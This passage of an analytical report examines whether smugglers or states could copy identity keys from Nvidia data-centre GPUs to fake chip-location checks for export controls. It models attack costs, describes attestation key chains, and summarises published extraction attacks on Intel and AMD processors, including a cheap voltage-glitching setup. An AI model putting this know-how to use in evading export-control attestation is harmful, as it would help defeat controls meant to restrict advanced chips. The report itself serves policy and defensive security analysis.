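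They also probably understate what an attacker can do with a side channel, such as the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. RAND gave side channels the same scores as breaking hardware protection. But a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a 256-bit private key is only 32 bytes. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, that extracting a full model this way would be impractical, but that extracting compact secrets, particularly keys and credentials, is more feasible.

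RAND counts an attack as a success if it works once against one target, but a smuggler has to repeat it on every chip without ruining too many of them. The experts disagreed most about the methods that matter here, which are physical access, supply chains and side channels. They also agreed less about states than about amateurs and criminals.

### What can a state do that a smuggler cannot?

Laboratories that certify secure hardware rate an attack by what it requires. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists the factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to samples, equipment, and the window of opportunity. A device is rated as more secure if only an attack that needs a lot of these can break it.

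Anyone who owns the chips already has two of the six. The owner can spend a year on one chip while the others earn money, whereas a thief who reaches a bank's security module may have only an hour with it before a guard returns.

An attacker developing an extraction method will ruin some chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 100 ruined chips cost $3 million, which is three times the whole budget of an OC3 operation but less than a third of an OC4 budget. A state could also use chips that police or customs have seized, or ones that have failed in its data centres, since a chip that can no longer train a model may still hold an intact key.

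States and smugglers differ more clearly in their access to equipment and expertise. Chip manufacturers run failure-analysis laboratories, where engineers open faulty chips and trace a defect to a single transistor or wire. An attacker needs much the same machines to look for a key in the silicon. A smuggler would have to rent time in such a laboratory and trust its staff to keep quiet, while a government can order one to help.

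Knowing the chip's design may matter more to an attacker than having any particular equipment. An attacker who knows where a chip stores its key and which circuits protect it can skip months of reverse engineering. States can get that knowledge by stealing design files or by placing their own people at the chipmaker. RAND's experts gave criminal groups at most a 20% chance of placing a candidate in a job, compared with 40–60% for an ordinary state operation and more than 80% for a top-priority one.

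A state also controls the surroundings of any chip on its territory. Police in Shenzhen, for example, will not interrupt a state attack on a chip there. RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their secrets in a country whose intelligence services target companies on its own soil.

CNAS notes that companies do not typically design the commercial versions of these security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It recommends hardening the features before they are used to enforce export controls.

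### What is known about China's capability?

China is the obvious candidate because it is the main target of the export controls. Public evidence about its ability to extract keys is indirect.

Hacking is the best-documented part of China's capability. RAND cites testimony from April 2023 in which Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Wray was speaking to the congressional subcommittee that sets the FBI's budget, so he had a reason to stress the threat. Even if the number is right, it is weak evidence of what China's laboratories can do. Hackers could steal a chip's design files or the maker's signing keys, but reading a key from silicon takes different skills.

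China almost certainly has the laboratory equipment and people who can use it, though this is an inference from its chip industry. Chinese companies such as Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips, and in 2025 Transformer mentioned a reported effort to triple the country's production of them within a year. An industry like that needs failure analysis, because a factory has to find out why its chips fail before it can fix them. It is less certain that anyone in China can defeat the protections around a key in a leading American chip, since finding a defect in your own design is easier than finding a secret in someone else's.

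There seems to be no public case of a Chinese laboratory or any smuggler copying an AI accelerator's identity key. This is only weak evidence that they cannot, because nobody has had much reason to do it while location checks are optional, and a state that succeeded would keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It is reasonable to assume that China could mount a serious attempt, but not to assume a particular cost or success rate.

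### When does key extraction pay?

Whether an attacker with the ability would bother depends on the number of chips. Suppose a smuggler spends a fixed amount F to develop a method of extraction, then applies it to N chips. Each attempt costs c. A share s of the chips survives, and each survivor brings a gain of m once it is working in China, after the smuggler has paid for it. Each ruined chip loses its purchase price, P. The average gain per chip is then s·m − c − (1 − s)·P, and the smuggler breaks even at

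N = F ÷ (s·m − c − (1 − s)·P)

Suppose F = $10 million, c = $2,000, s = 0.9, P = $30,000 and m = $15,000. Surviving chips bring in an average of 0.9 × $15,000 = $13,500 per attempt. Each attempt costs $2,000, and losing one $30,000 chip in ten adds an average of $3,000. That leaves $8,500 per attempt, so the smuggler recovers the $10 million after about 1,180 chips. All five inputs are assumptions, though the $10 million matches RAND's budget for an OC4 operation.

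Real smuggling operations are often larger than that. The table uses the same assumptions for volumes from public reports and estimates. Where a source gives only a dollar value, the number of chips is a rough estimate that assumes $30,000 per chip.

| Smuggled chips | Number | Gain or loss after the $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments C4ADS traced between 2022 and 2025, worth $13.4 million | about 450 | −$6 million |
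| The Malaysian shell company's order | 2,400 | +$10 million |
| One large shipment of the kind Grunewald describes | 10,000 | +$75 million |
| Three months of smuggling in 2025, worth $1 billion | about 33,000 | +$273 million |
| One estimate for all of 2024 and 2025 | 450,000 | +$3.8 billion |

The $1 billion figure comes from a Financial Times investigation, cited by Transformer, that followed Nvidia chips through ports in Southeast Asia. Grunewald told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

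The last two rows combine the business of many smugglers, and probably several models of chip. Far fewer smugglers would break even if each had to develop a separate method for each model, so they would do better to share methods. One laboratory could extract keys for all of them and charge a fee per chip, and a government could offer the service free to companies it wanted to help.

The assumed price has only a modest effect on how much a smuggler must spend on chips to recover the $10 million. If a chip costs $20,000 and the gain is still half its price, the break-even point rises to 2,000 chips. At $50,000 it falls to about 645. Either way, the chips cost $30 million to $40 million in total, about what the 2025 trade moved in three or four days.

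With the other inputs unchanged, the smuggler loses money on the average chip if fewer than 71% survive extraction, and so can't break even at any number of chips. A method that destroys half the chips loses an average of $9,500 per attempt. But if stealing one class-wide secret gives the attacker the keys of a whole chip model, the individual chips need no further work, so c is zero, s is 1, and the smuggler breaks even at about 670 chips.

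The gain m should include only what the smuggler gets from having the key, which is almost nothing as long as smugglers can ignore location checks without consequences. Under the other assumptions, the attack is unprofitable at any volume unless m exceeds about $5,600. If smuggling a chip earns $15,000 in total, copying keys makes sense only when ignoring the checks would put more than 37% of that at risk. Requiring a licence for the chip to run would put nearly all of it at risk.

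Alternatives to smuggling also limit m. If a Chinese company can rent the same chips abroad or buy a domestic chip that is nearly as good, it will not pay much extra for a smuggled one. Transformer predicted in 2025 that looser American export rules would reduce demand for smuggled chips but not end it, because Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips remained banned and were far better than anything China could make.

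An attacker can treat the risk of discovery as another fixed cost. Suppose a legitimate cloud company believes there is a 10% chance that someone will notice its decoys, and that it would then lose $100 million in business. The expected loss is $10 million, which doubles F and raises the break-even point to about 2,350 chips. A shell company has no other business to lose, so its expected loss is close to zero. This is a reason to worry more about new buyers than about established ones.

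The formula leaves out how long the work takes. If each chip needs one day on a machine and the laboratory has ten machines, 10,000 chips take 1,000 days, or nearly three years. By then newer chips will have made the first ones much less valuable. The formula may therefore show a profit on 10,000 chips even when the method is too slow for somebody who wants a working data centre this year.

States can do the same calculation with different inputs. RAND points out that they reuse the tools they build up, so another attack costs them much less than the first. A state that already has the laboratory and most of the method, and has to spend only $1 million to adapt it to a new chip, breaks even at about 120 chips. An OC5 operation that spent its full $1 billion would need about 118,000 chips to break even, roughly a quarter of the estimated number smuggled in 2024 and 2025. No ordinary smuggler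 could recover that much, but a national AI programme might consider it worthwhile, and a military programme would not base m on resale prices.

### Could an attacker steal the keys from the maker instead?

An attacker who steals secrets from the chip's maker does not need to touch the chips. As with a class-wide secret, the cost per chip is close to zero and no chip is destroyed. At a gain of $15,000 per chip, a $1 million operation recovers its cost after 67 chips. The value of the theft depends on which secret is stolen.

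*Key provisioning records* are the files a factory creates when it gives each chip its device identity key. If the factory generates the private keys on its own computers and then writes them into the chips, a copy of each key exists outside the chip, at least briefly. A thief who got those records would have the same keys as the chips, so checking signatures against a registry of public keys would not expose the thief's as fake. The keys of 450,000 chips would fit into about 14 megabytes, small enough to attach to an email. If each chip instead generates its own private key and reveals only the public one, a thief could not use the records to forge a chip's signature.

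*Certificate authority keys* sign the chips' certificates. A thief could use one to certify new keys for decoys, unless the landmarks checked each key against a registry. Makers have good reason to guard these keys more closely than any others, ideally by keeping them in a device that is never connected to a network.

*Firmware-signing keys* let a chip verify that its built-in software comes from the maker. Someone who steals one can write altered firmware that the chip accepts as genuine, though the theft does not directly reveal any chip's identity key. If firmware can read the identity key, the altered version can send it to the attacker, and the same method works on every chip of that model without a laboratory. If the hardware only lets firmware request signatures, the attacker can make the chip sign false statements but cannot move the key to a decoy.

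The RAND category closest to stealing a certificate authority's key is gaining access to secret material that undermines a protocol. The experts gave criminal groups and ordinary state operations a 20–40% chance of succeeding, and top-priority state operations 40–60%. They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security, so a chip maker that guards its signing keys properly should do better. The estimates for bribery are much higher, but RAND counts a bribe as successful if it brings the attacker any closer to the target, and an attacker who has bribed one engineer would still have much more to do to get the key.

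Other companies in the supply chain may also be easier targets than the maker. Designing, fabricating, packaging and testing a chip can involve several companies, and any of them might handle keys or the equipment that writes them. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, proposes a way to measure how much worse a threat becomes when adversaries at different stages work together. For example, a worker at a test site might have access to encrypted key files, and a worker at the design company might know the password, but neither could do much alone. State attackers have been willing to mount operations this complex. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, first attacked five vendors and set up several front companies.

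In February 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and began to publish what it had taken, including employees' credentials, proprietary files, and two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, because it makes exceptions for old certificates. Criminals soon used the keys to make malware look like Nvidia software.

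Those two keys signed software that runs on the host computer. They could not sign a GPU's attestation report or certify a GPU's identity, so they would not have helped anyone build a decoy. There is no public evidence that the group obtained device identity keys, the certificate authority keys that certify them, or the keys that sign GPU firmware. The theft happened a month before Nvidia announced the H100, so the company had not yet sold any of the chips that smugglers now want most.

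The break-in is still a reason to take this route seriously, because Lapsus$ reached private signing keys despite being a criminal group rather than a state. RAND lists the same group's theft of source code from Microsoft among breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security. A well-run company protects the keys that certify chips more strongly than those that sign drivers, and stores the two separately. But an intrusion at the maker needs no microscope and ruins no chips, and a single success could compromise every chip of a model.

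## How do today's AI accelerators store and protect their keys?

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs hold a device identity key in fuses, the chip's one-time programmable memory, and derive a separate attestation key when they start up. Nvidia claims the design resists software attacks and basic physical attacks. It makes no such claim about attacks by an owner who takes the chip to a well-equipped laboratory.

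Nvidia built this system for confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a computer without trusting whoever operates it. Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on GPUs in someone else's data centre. Before sending any records, its software requests a signed report from the GPU showing that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware. A location check could use the same keys. Nvidia introduced full confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations.

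Nvidia has published overviews and patents but keeps most of the firmware secret, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the details. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University intercepted the messages between Nvidia's driver and an H100 and compared them with the patents. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier account by the same team. The researchers could see what entered and left the GPU, but not what its security processors did.

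### From the fuses to a signed report

Nvidia burns a unique, unchangeable device identity key into each GPU during manufacturing and issues a certificate for the matching public key. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2, a small security processor on the GPU, can access the private key. They base this on Nvidia's patents, which are weaker evidence than a test of the chip because they use broad language to cover many possible designs.

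When the GPU starts, each component checks the next one's firmware before letting it run:

1. Some boards have an extra security chip, Microchip's CEC1736. It checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP). Permanent code in the FSP checks the same firmware again.
2. The Nvidia driver on the host sends the FSP some starting firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. The FSP checks Nvidia's signature on it.
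3. The starting firmware loads the GSP's main firmware and checks that too. The GSP then starts SEC2.

During start-up, the GPU also creates its attestation key. It mixes a secret from its fuses with measurements of its firmware, which are hashes that change if the firmware changes. In outline,

attestation key = f(S, M)

where S is the fused secret, M is the set of measurements, and f is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. M is not secret, because Nvidia publishes the values it expects. S is what prevents outsiders from computing the key. The GPU then uses its device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

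This arrangement limits the damage from some key thefts. If a firmware flaw exposes the attestation key, Nvidia can fix the flaw with new firmware, which changes M and therefore the key. Nvidia cannot replace a stolen device identity key, because the fuses are permanent.

In the team's 2025 account, M comes from measuring security fuses that Nvidia sets at manufacture, rather than firmware. If that is right, the attestation key would survive most firmware updates, and a stolen copy would stay current for much longer. The 2026 description is probably more reliable because it is later and more explicit, but the team could not observe the derivation in either case.

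A verifier (the landmark, or a service working for it) needs a chain of five certificates to check a GPU. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver supplies the other three, one each for Nvidia's root authority, the chip model, and the Nvidia authority that certifies individual devices. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, since a dishonest host could otherwise supply a false root and build a false chain on it. It then checks the signatures up to the root and asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

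If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the attestation report and checks its signature. The report has 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier compares these hashes with reference lists that Nvidia publishes for each version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

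*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how CENSUS, a Greek security company, tested this process on H100s in Google's cloud. The signed measurements covered the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself, so a GPU can produce a correct report on a host with malicious software. The testers also had to link the GPU's attestation to the CPU's by hand, because Intel's service for checking both together did not work on Google's machines. A landmark likewise cannot rely on a valid GPU report to show that the host sending it is trustworthy, which is another reason to time only messages that the GPU itself has signed.

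### What could a thief do with each key?

If the decoy in Johor has the device identity key of a GPU in Shenzhen, it can certify its own attestation keys. The real GPU's attestation key changes, so the verifier cannot check for a specific key and accepts any key with a valid certificate.

The 64 measurements do not stop the decoy either, because they are numbers in a signed message and the verifier relies on the signer to report them accurately. The decoy can copy the right values from Nvidia's reference lists or from an old report by the real GPU.

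A copied attestation key is less useful because it is tied to one firmware version. Suppose a smuggler copies the key while the GPU runs version 1, and Nvidia then releases version 2. A GPU running version 2 derives a new key, but the old key's certificate remains valid. A decoy with the old key can keep reporting version 1 until the verifier stops accepting that version or Nvidia revokes the certificate. If the verifier required new firmware within a month of each release, the smuggler would have to repeat the theft on every chip after each update.

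The fused secret S would let the smuggler avoid that work. Anyone who knows S, the new measurements and the function f can compute the attestation key for version 2. The decoy would still need a certificate for that key, but the real GPU would produce one as soon as the smuggler installed version 2 in Shenzhen. S could therefore be almost as useful as the device identity key to somebody who still has the chip. It is unclear from public descriptions whether S and the device identity key are separate secrets or the GPU derives both from the same fuses.

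| Stolen secret | What the thief gains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Session keys | Access to data passing between one GPU and its driver | Until the GPU resets |
| Attestation key | Valid reports for the firmware that was running at the time of the theft | Until the verifier rejects that firmware or Nvidia revokes the certificate |
| Fused secret S | Attestation keys for later firmware, with certificates from the real GPU | As long as the thief can run the GPU and its identity certificate is valid |
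| Device identity key | The ability to certify any attestation key | Until Nvidia revokes the GPU's identity certificate |

The session keys protect customers' data while it travels between the CPU and the GPU. Gu and colleagues count 44 of them on an H100: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data. The GPU and the driver agree on new keys for each session. Stealing these keys could expose customer data, such as a hospital's records, but it would not help a decoy pass a location check.

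### Which processor signs the report?

Public sources disagree about which component does this. In the patents, it is SEC2. The diagrams of Hopper in *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft, show the FSP and a block of identity-key fuses, but not SEC2. Gu and colleagues associate the device identity certificate with permanent start-up code in the GSP.

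Gu and colleagues suggest that Nvidia moved the task from one processor to another as the design developed. They argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 doesn't affect security, because the customer has to trust both. That argument is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to send data.

It matters more to someone who wants to copy the key. An attacker who measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions needs to know which circuit handles the secret and when. The amount of software with access to the key also matters. The GSP runs a lot of management firmware, and the researchers found 1,588 types of command for it in Nvidia's development kit. If this firmware could read the key, any serious bug in it could expose the key, whereas a small processor with few functions has less code to attack. Nobody outside Nvidia seems to have shown that the GSP's main firmware can reach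 the identity key.

Even if only SEC2 has access to the private key, the public descriptions do not make clear whether its firmware can read the key or can only use the hardware to sign with it. A firmware flaw could give an attacker a key to copy into a decoy only if the firmware can read it.

The flaws that Gu and colleagues found do not expose the identity key. They read every address in a 16-megabyte block of control registers on an H100, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the addresses returned zero and 1,042 returned another value. Nvidia has not documented what most of those registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they must stay visible. They also found that the driver and the GSP encrypt the contents of their messages but leave much of the surrounding information readable, such as each message's position in the queue. A hostile operator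 could use this to follow what the GPU is doing and perhaps to reorder or repeat some commands.

The researchers reported these problems to Nvidia. All of them concern traffic outside the GPU, because that is what the team could intercept. The team did not physically attack the chip, so the experiments are not evidence that its fuses would withstand such an attack.

### What does Nvidia claim about physical attacks?

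Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the threats the design is meant to handle, including software attacks, attempts to go back to older software, attacks on the cryptography, replayed data and "basic physical attacks". It puts "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope.

The white paper does not define the boundary between basic and sophisticated attacks, but it gives an example of a basic one. An attacker might place an interposer, a device that records the data passing between two components, between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU encrypts that data, so the recording is useless. Excluded attacks, according to Gu and colleagues, include opening the GPU's package to probe its internal wiring or the memory inside.

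Their 2025 account calls such attacks highly impractical. The 2026 paper more cautiously calls them technically challenging and risky, with a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. A smuggler who ruins too many chips loses money even if the attack yields their keys. But the researchers are discussing attacks that spy on a GPU while it is running. A key in fuses remains there when the power is off, so an attacker who wants only the key may not need to keep the chip running during the attack.

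Gu and colleagues explain that the H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package, because the threat model excludes attackers who open the package to read it. The GPU relies on access controls instead.

This does not mean the fuses are equally exposed. A company can exclude an attack because it has no defence, or because it does not want to guarantee the one it has. Hopper seems to have some physical defences, since the talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud lists "Hardware Fault Injection Counter Measures" among its features. These are meant to stop an attacker from briefly disturbing the chip to cause an error the attacker can exploit. The slides do not explain how the countermeasures work or how well they did in tests.

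The white paper also has a section on side-channel attacks, but it uses the term differently from most research on key extraction. The section is about the small computer on a server's motherboard that technicians use to manage the machine remotely. Nvidia limits what that computer can access on the GPU. In confidential mode, Nvidia also switches off JTAG, a standard debugging connection, and the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. These are sensible precautions for protecting customers' data, but none of them would stop somebody from measuring the chip's power use while it signs.

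A smuggler who owns a GPU can also turn off confidential mode and reset the chip, which brings back the performance counters and possibly the debugging connection. The attestation report records the mode, so a landmark could require confidential mode during location checks. But the smuggler could extract the key with the mode off, then use it in a decoy that reports the mode as on. The key therefore has to be protected in every mode, and the white paper does not explain how the fuses are shielded when confidential computing is off.

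Confidential computing and location checks also face different attackers. A cloud company that attacked its own GPUs to steal a customer's data would risk its whole business and would usually have to hide the attack from the customer. A smuggler owns the chip and has no customer to deceive. Nvidia's threat model includes a hostile operator with physical access, which many products' threat models do not, but it does not cover the laboratory attacks that a smuggler or a state would use.

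Nvidia's white paper therefore supports Brass and Aarne's assumption of a secret key only against attackers who use software or tap the wires around the GPU. Nvidia does not claim that the key is impossible to extract. More attacks also come to count as "basic" as equipment gets cheaper. In 2025, TEE.fail used a homemade interposer to take attestation keys from server CPUs.

### What has the H100's certification tested?

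The H100 has one relevant security certification, FIPS 140-3 at Level 2. FIPS 140-3 is the standard that the US and Canadian governments use for products that contain cryptography, and it has four levels. Corsec, a consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the process, announced the certification in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*.

Level 2 mainly adds a requirement for tamper evidence, such as a coating or seal that shows marks when somebody has tried to get inside. This helps an honest owner who worries that a stranger has interfered with a device. It does little against an owner who opens the device himself, because a landmark hundreds of kilometres away cannot detect the marks and a decoy will not report them. Level 2 also does not require a laboratory to show that the chip's power use reveals nothing about its keys. The higher levels require a stronger physical barrier.

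NIST publishes a security policy with each certificate, in which the vendor must list the product's keys and how it stores them. An attacker or a regulator can learn a good deal about a design from this document, but not how many weeks a laboratory would need to break it, which is what matters for the cost of a decoy.

Nvidia probably received the H100's FIPS 140 certificate around the end of July 2026, more than four years after it announced the chip and some 29 months after the chip appeared in a list of products in testing. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a copy of that official list, has an entry for the H100 dated 22 February 2024. The H100's certificate is number 5446, and atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a list kept by a testing laboratory, gives 28 July 2026 as the date of number 5445. The slides in the 2023 talk had already listed "FIPS 140-3 Level 2 Cryptography" as a feature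 of Hopper.

A regulator that accepted only certified chips for location checks would face the same delay with each new generation. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* lists an Nvidia module for Vera as entering review on 16 September 2026. Vera is the CPU that Nvidia pairs with its Rubin GPUs, so a certificate for this module would not cover the GPUs' own keys.

### How Intel protects its fused keys

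More is publicly known about the fuses in Intel's server CPUs, which makes them a useful comparison. CENSUS describes the keys that Intel's TDX relies on. TDX is a confidential-computing system that often runs alongside Nvidia's.

Intel burns two secrets into fuses in each processor. It keeps a copy of the first, the Root Provisioning Key, in its own secure device and uses it to recognise the processor later. The processor derives its attestation key from the second, the Root Seal Key, of which Intel keeps no copy. The fuses hold both secrets only in encrypted form, and all processors of the same microarchitecture share the 128-bit key that decrypts them.

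| Question | Intel CPUs with TDX | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| What do the fuses hold? | Two secrets unique to the processor | A unique device identity key, and perhaps a separate secret for deriving attestation keys |
| Does the chip store them encrypted? | Yes, under a key common to the microarchitecture | Not described in the white paper |
| Does the maker keep a copy? | Of one secret but not the other | Not described in the white paper |
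| What produces the attestation key? | The secret that Intel does not keep | A fused secret and measurements of the chip's state |

If the fuses are encrypted, an attacker who reads them also needs the shared key to get anything useful. But every processor in the family contains the same shared key, so the attacker has to find it only once and can then attack each further chip just by reading its fuses. In the earlier break-even formula, encryption raises F, the fixed cost of developing a method, but hardly changes c, the cost of each chip. It would therefore help more against a smuggler with a few hundred chips than against a state with a hundred thousand.

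A thief who has the shared key still needs to read each processor's own fuses, so the shared key is less dangerous than a class-wide secret from which the thief could compute every chip's key.

Keeping a copy of keys outside the chip also carries risks. CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so Intel could in theory sign a false report that every verifier would accept. CENSUS considers this unlikely because Intel would have to act maliciously, but the same ability would be valuable to a thief inside Intel's systems. It would be useful to know whether Nvidia's factory or the chip generates each device identity key, since that determines whether the factory ever has private keys to steal.

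### Caliptra, an open design

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its secrets and starts before everything else. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. A chipmaker can build Caliptra into a processor or accelerator instead of designing its own root of trust, and outsiders can read the code and circuit descriptions.

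Each chip with Caliptra has a unique device secret, a random number that is stored encrypted in its fuses, as in Intel's CPUs. The decryption key comes from the chip's circuitry or from a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences. At start-up, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the device secret and places it in a store where firmware can use it in calculations but cannot read it.

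Caliptra then derives a series of keys:

1. The unique device secret produces the permanent device identity key, which the maker certifies.
2. Caliptra mixes in further random data, which someone can add after the chip leaves the factory. This gives a local identity key.
3. It mixes in a measurement of the first piece of changeable firmware to get another key.
4. It mixes in a measurement of the main firmware to get the key for day-to-day use.

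Each key certifies the next, so a thief gains far more from stealing the device identity key than the last key in the chain, as with Nvidia's keys.

The random data that the buyer adds in step 2 protects against theft at the factory. Somebody who copied the device secret there would not know this data, so they could not compute the chip's local identity key. This helps a cloud company that distrusts its suppliers, but it does not protect a landmark against a dishonest buyer, because a smuggler who buys the chip can control the data added in that step.

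Keeping the secret out of firmware's reach is more useful here, because a decoy-builder who found a firmware bug could then get signatures but not the key. How well the storage resists physical attack still depends on choices that the open code does not determine, such as the type of fuse, the circuit layout and the source of the decryption key. If every chip of a model uses the same decryption key, an attacker again has to find it only once.

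A company's support for Caliptra does not show which of its accelerators, if any, contain it. Nvidia helped to launch the project, but public accounts of Hopper and Blackwell describe Nvidia's own processors, the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. A regulator who wanted to rely on Caliptra would have to ask whether each chip model contains it and which options the maker chose.

### Newer Nvidia chips and other makers

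The white paper describes the same kind of fused key for Hopper and Blackwell. Most of the differences it lists concern customers' data. For example, Blackwell can encrypt traffic between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted when it runs eight GPUs as one protected group. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that Blackwell relies more on SEC2 during start-up. If so, an attacker who knows how an H100 handles its keys might have to adapt their method for a Blackwell chip.

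NVIDIA's confidential-computing page describes Rubin as the third generation of the technology. A full Rubin rack joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one protected system with attestation rooted in hardware. The page is meant for customers and does not describe how the GPUs store their keys. If the rack attested as a single system, its one signature would not reveal that somebody had removed ten GPUs, so a landmark checking location would need a signature from each of the 72.

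Where the key is stored also matters for AMD's Instinct and Intel's Gaudi accelerators, which customers buy and install in their own data centres, as they do Nvidia's. Many chips check that their firmware comes from the maker, but this check needs only a public key, which can be the same on every chip of a model. A chip with secure firmware may therefore lack the unique private key that a location check requires.

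Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, and mostly rent them out from data centres they run. Both companies also put separate security chips in their servers, called Titan at Google and Nitro at Amazon, which can prove that a server is genuine. But if the security chip holds the only private key, an owner could move the accelerators to Shenzhen and leave the security chip in Johor to answer the landmarks, without copying any key. This risk is small while Google and Amazon keep the hardware in their own buildings, but it would grow if they sold it to unvetted companies.

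Huawei's Ascend accelerators are Chinese products, so the US government has no reason to check whether they are in China. Their design matters here mainly as evidence of skill, because engineers who can build a secure key store for an accelerator know a good deal about where to look for weaknesses in another company's key store.

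## Have keys been taken from comparable chips without opening them?

Researchers have copied attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors, and signing keys from dedicated security chips, without opening the packages that house the silicon. Several of these attacks needed only software, and the most expensive needed about $11,000 of equipment. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on the identity key of a data-centre GPU.

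A smuggler has good reason to prefer these attacks, because the chip usually still works afterwards. In the earlier break-even example, the smuggler lost money on average if fewer than 71% of the chips survived.

An attacker can extract a key without opening the chip's package in four main ways. The attacker can exploit a software flaw by running a program that reads the key or takes over the small processor that holds it. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures something that varies with the key while the chip signs, such as the time it takes, the power it draws or the radio waves it emits. In fault injection, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip to cause a mistake that helps the attack, such as skipping a security check. Finally, if a processor keeps secrets in separate memory chips, the attacker can intercept the traffic between the processor and those chips.

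### Intel's attestation keys and the shared cache

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. SGX lets a program run in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. One of Intel's own enclaves holds the attestation key and signs reports. This enclave runs on the same cores as other programs, so the key passes through the same caches (small, fast memories on the chip).

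In 2018 Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published Foreshadow, an attack that took the key from such a cache. Processors save time by starting on instructions before checking whether the program may run them, and discard the results if the check fails. On Intel's processors, this discarded work could use secrets from the cache and leave traces that another program could detect by timing its own memory accesses. The attackers needed control of the machine's software but no equipment. With the key, they could forge reports on any computer. Intel's scheme at the time also concealed which processor had signed a report, so a verifier could not easily tell which processor's key had leaked. Intel released new microcode (updatable instructions inside the processor) and gave updated machines new attestation keys.

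Stephan van Schaik and colleagues extracted the key again in 2020. Their attack, SGAxe, worked on machines with all of Intel's updates, which had closed one leak from the cache but left another open. Intel again responded with new microcode and new keys. Neither attack damaged the processor.

### Three attacks on AMD's secure processor

Researchers extracted keys from the AMD Secure Processor in 2019, 2021 and 2026. This small processor, separate from the main cores, holds AMD's attestation keys and signs reports for SEV, AMD's technology for encrypting virtual machines (the simulated computers that cloud customers rent). Nvidia's GPUs also use a small security processor for signing, so AMD's record is probably a better guide to them than Intel's.

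In 2019 Robert Buhren, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert used flaws in the firmware of AMD's first Epyc server processors to install their own firmware and read out the endorsement key, which links the chip to AMD. They needed no equipment. AMD could correct the firmware, but the key never changed, so a stolen copy stayed valid. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that an attacker could also reinstall the old firmware, steal the key and then sign reports with any firmware version in them.

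AMD's answer, which arrived with the third generation of Epyc, was to tie the key to the firmware version. Suppose S is a secret in the fuses, h is a hash function and v is the version number, from 0 to 255. The permanent start-up code passes on only

secret for version v = S hashed 255 − v times.

Firmware version 10 receives S hashed 245 times. Hashing the result once more gives the secret for version 9, but nobody can feasibly reverse the hash to get the secret for version 11. A thief who exploits old firmware therefore gets only old keys, which verifiers can refuse. (The real design repeats this for several layers of firmware.) The scheme fails if somebody obtains S.

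In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used fault injection to recover the secrets behind both the old fixed keys and the new versioned keys in AMD's Epyc processors. They briefly lowered the supply voltage while the start-up code was checking a public key, and the processor accepted their key in place of AMD's and ran their firmware. The attack worked on all three generations of Epyc that supported SEV. As proof, they signed the paper's title and published the signatures, which anyone can check against AMD's public keys.

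Their equipment was a $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash memory programmer. Preparing each processor by hand took about half an hour, and the first success took less than six hours. Once they had found good settings, only about one attempt in 500 to 800 worked, but the microcontroller reset the processor and retried automatically, and the average wait for a success was between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes. The processors remained usable as servers. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement about the attack.

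Cheap equipment also makes it easier to speed up extraction by attacking many chips at once. If an attack like this worked on a GPU and took six hours per chip, 100 test benches could process 10,000 chips in 25 days. At $42 each, the benches would cost $4,200. The half-hour of preparation per chip would add up to 5,000 hours of work, about two and a half years for one person but a few weeks for a large team.

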